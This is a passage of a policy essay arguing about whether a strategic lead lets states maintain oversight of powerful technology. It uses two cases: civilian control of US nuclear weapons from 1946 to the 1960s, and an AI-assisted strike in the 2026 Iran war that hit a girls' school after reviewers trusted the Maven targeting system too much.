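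They think the difference between good and bad versions of each arrangement is larger than the difference between having one project and having several. For example, a national project could do only the basic training and safety testing, and leave companies to adapt and sell its models. Alternatively, several developers could continue to compete but need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. This would set a common rule at home without creating a monopoly, but it would not bind China. Forethought has since published a series on international AGI projects. Such projects would reduce rivalry between states to the extent that the main rivals joined.

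### Who controlled American nuclear weapons

The history of nuclear weapons offers a rough test of whether a lead makes a state more careful. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons until the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. It kept an advantage through the 1950s but lost much of it from the early 1960s, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026). If a lead allows more oversight, civilian control of the weapons should have been tightest during the American monopoly and loosest after the advantage shrank.

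Control of American nuclear weapons was tight at first. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave custody of the weapons to a new civilian agency, the Atomic Energy Commission, and the armed forces could receive them only if the president ordered it. In July 1948, while the Soviet Union was blockading West Berlin, defence secretary James Forrestal asked President Harry Truman to transfer the weapons to the military. Truman refused. He could accept some delay in an emergency because no enemy could destroy the American bombs in a nuclear attack.

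This step fits the argument from slack, although civilian custody of the nuclear cores also added little delay at the time. The United States had only about 50 bombs in 1948, and a large team needed roughly two days to assemble one. Civilian control was also weaker in practice than in law, because soldiers guarded the commission's weapon storage sites.

Civilian custody weakened as the rivalry grew. In April 1951, during the Korean War, Truman gave the Air Force nine nuclear cores in case the war spread. His successor, Dwight Eisenhower, moved many more weapons to military bases, and by the end of the decade the armed forces held most of the stockpile. In the late 1950s, Eisenhower also gave senior commanders advance permission to use nuclear weapons in certain emergencies, such as to defend against an air attack or to strike back if a nuclear attack had made it impossible to reach the president.

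These steps fit the claim that rivals make oversight harder to keep, since a Soviet attack could have destroyed American bombers or killed the president before anyone gave an order. But the United States had roughly ten times as many nuclear weapons as the Soviet Union in both 1953 and 1960, and this lead did not give the president more time to decide. A state with the best AI could likewise be far ahead in total strength and still have only minutes to respond.

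The transfer to the military was also partly a result of new technology. Designers began to seal the core inside the bomb, which made the bomb quicker to use but meant that civilians could no longer keep the core separately. But the wish for faster weapons had encouraged that technology.

The next change doesn't fit the argument from slack. In 1960, members of Congress visiting Europe found American nuclear bombs loaded on allied aircraft with very little American protection. In June 1962, President John F. Kennedy ordered locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe so that they could be used only with a code from a higher authority. The Cuban missile crisis began four months later. The United States had tightened its control while its lead was shrinking and the danger of war was high.

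The United States could accept the locks because they hardly slowed anyone who had permission to use a weapon. The locks also protected the country, since a rogue officer or a thief who used a bomb in Europe could have started a nuclear war. Like the loan review that prevents more losses than it costs, this kind of oversight was worth having even under intense competition.

Control stayed looser where speed seemed more important. The Navy kept similar locks off its submarine missiles for decades, and Presidents Kennedy and Johnson kept forms of Eisenhower's advance permission. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, wrote in 2004 that the Air Force had for years set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, the codes provided only nominal control.

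The nuclear case up to about 1960 therefore supports the argument from slack, but the locks show that a state with a strong rival can still improve oversight when doing so slows it down only a little. It is also a single case, and it concerns which people controlled a weapon. Eisenhower delegated decisions to commanders who could still refuse to attack, and a state that delegated the same decisions to AI might lose that protection.

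### AI targeting in the Iran war

The United States and Israel had overwhelming military superiority when they attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. According to O'Connor (2026), in the Newsweek article *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with the help of Palantir's AI-enabled Maven Smart System. One of the targets was a girls' school in Minab. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children, while Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, puts it at 175 or more.

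Members of Congress demanded in July that the Pentagon release the findings of its investigation into the Iran school strike (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but it had not done so by late November. The most detailed account comes from officials who took part in the review and spoke to Bloomberg. They blamed bad intelligence, old satellite images and too much trust in Maven (Torpey, 2026, *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike*).

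American databases still listed the site as a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards, even though walls had apparently separated the school from the base by 2017. An analyst noticed changes there as early as 2019, but recorded them in a system that wasn't linked to the main targeting database. Maven then recommended the site as a target for the first day. Some of its users expected it to warn them about outdated records, though it is unclear why. Preparing target lists now took minutes instead of hours.

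Palantir told Bloomberg that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. Palantir and the officials could both be right, since software can work as designed while its users check too little. After the strike, Palantir added a feature that looks for inconsistencies human reviewers may have missed, and a person familiar with the work said it had already found some.

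The government had begun to cut oversight before the war. In 2025 it ended a Pentagon programme for protecting civilians while defence secretary Pete Hegseth was making "lethality" a priority, according to *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026). *Pentagon Slashed Civilian Harm Reduction Staff and Is Instead Using AI* (Zhang, 2026) reports that Central Command, which was responsible for the war, had cut its team for preventing civilian harm from ten people to one. Torpey adds that nobody from the Pentagon's civilian-harm teams reviewed the school before the missiles were launched.

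A basic check might have found the error, because the school had its own website and appeared on Google Maps. If comparing a target with a recent satellite image and an online map takes ten minutes, checking 1,000 targets would take 167 hours. The original team of ten could have finished in about two eight-hour days, while one person would have needed 21 days. The United States chose when to start the war, so it could probably have waited two days.

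The US government was under some pressure to move quickly. A surprise attack works best if it hits many targets before the enemy can move people and weapons, and competition with stronger powers such as China may have encouraged Hegseth's "AI-first" strategy. But Iran could not have forced the Pentagon to dismiss nine of the ten people on that team. The political priorities of American leaders explain that decision better. Most of the harm fell on Iranian families, who had no say in American policy, so the government had less incentive to prevent it.

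Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told Newsweek that the people who review targets have very little time and that leaders have confused speed with victory. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on civilian harm, said that armed forces rarely ask for AI tools with features that protect civilians, so they don't get them. Lewis was more worried about whether anyone checks the results afterwards than about whether a person or a machine makes the decision. O'Connor recalls that an American warship shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing 290 people, and that no AI was involved.
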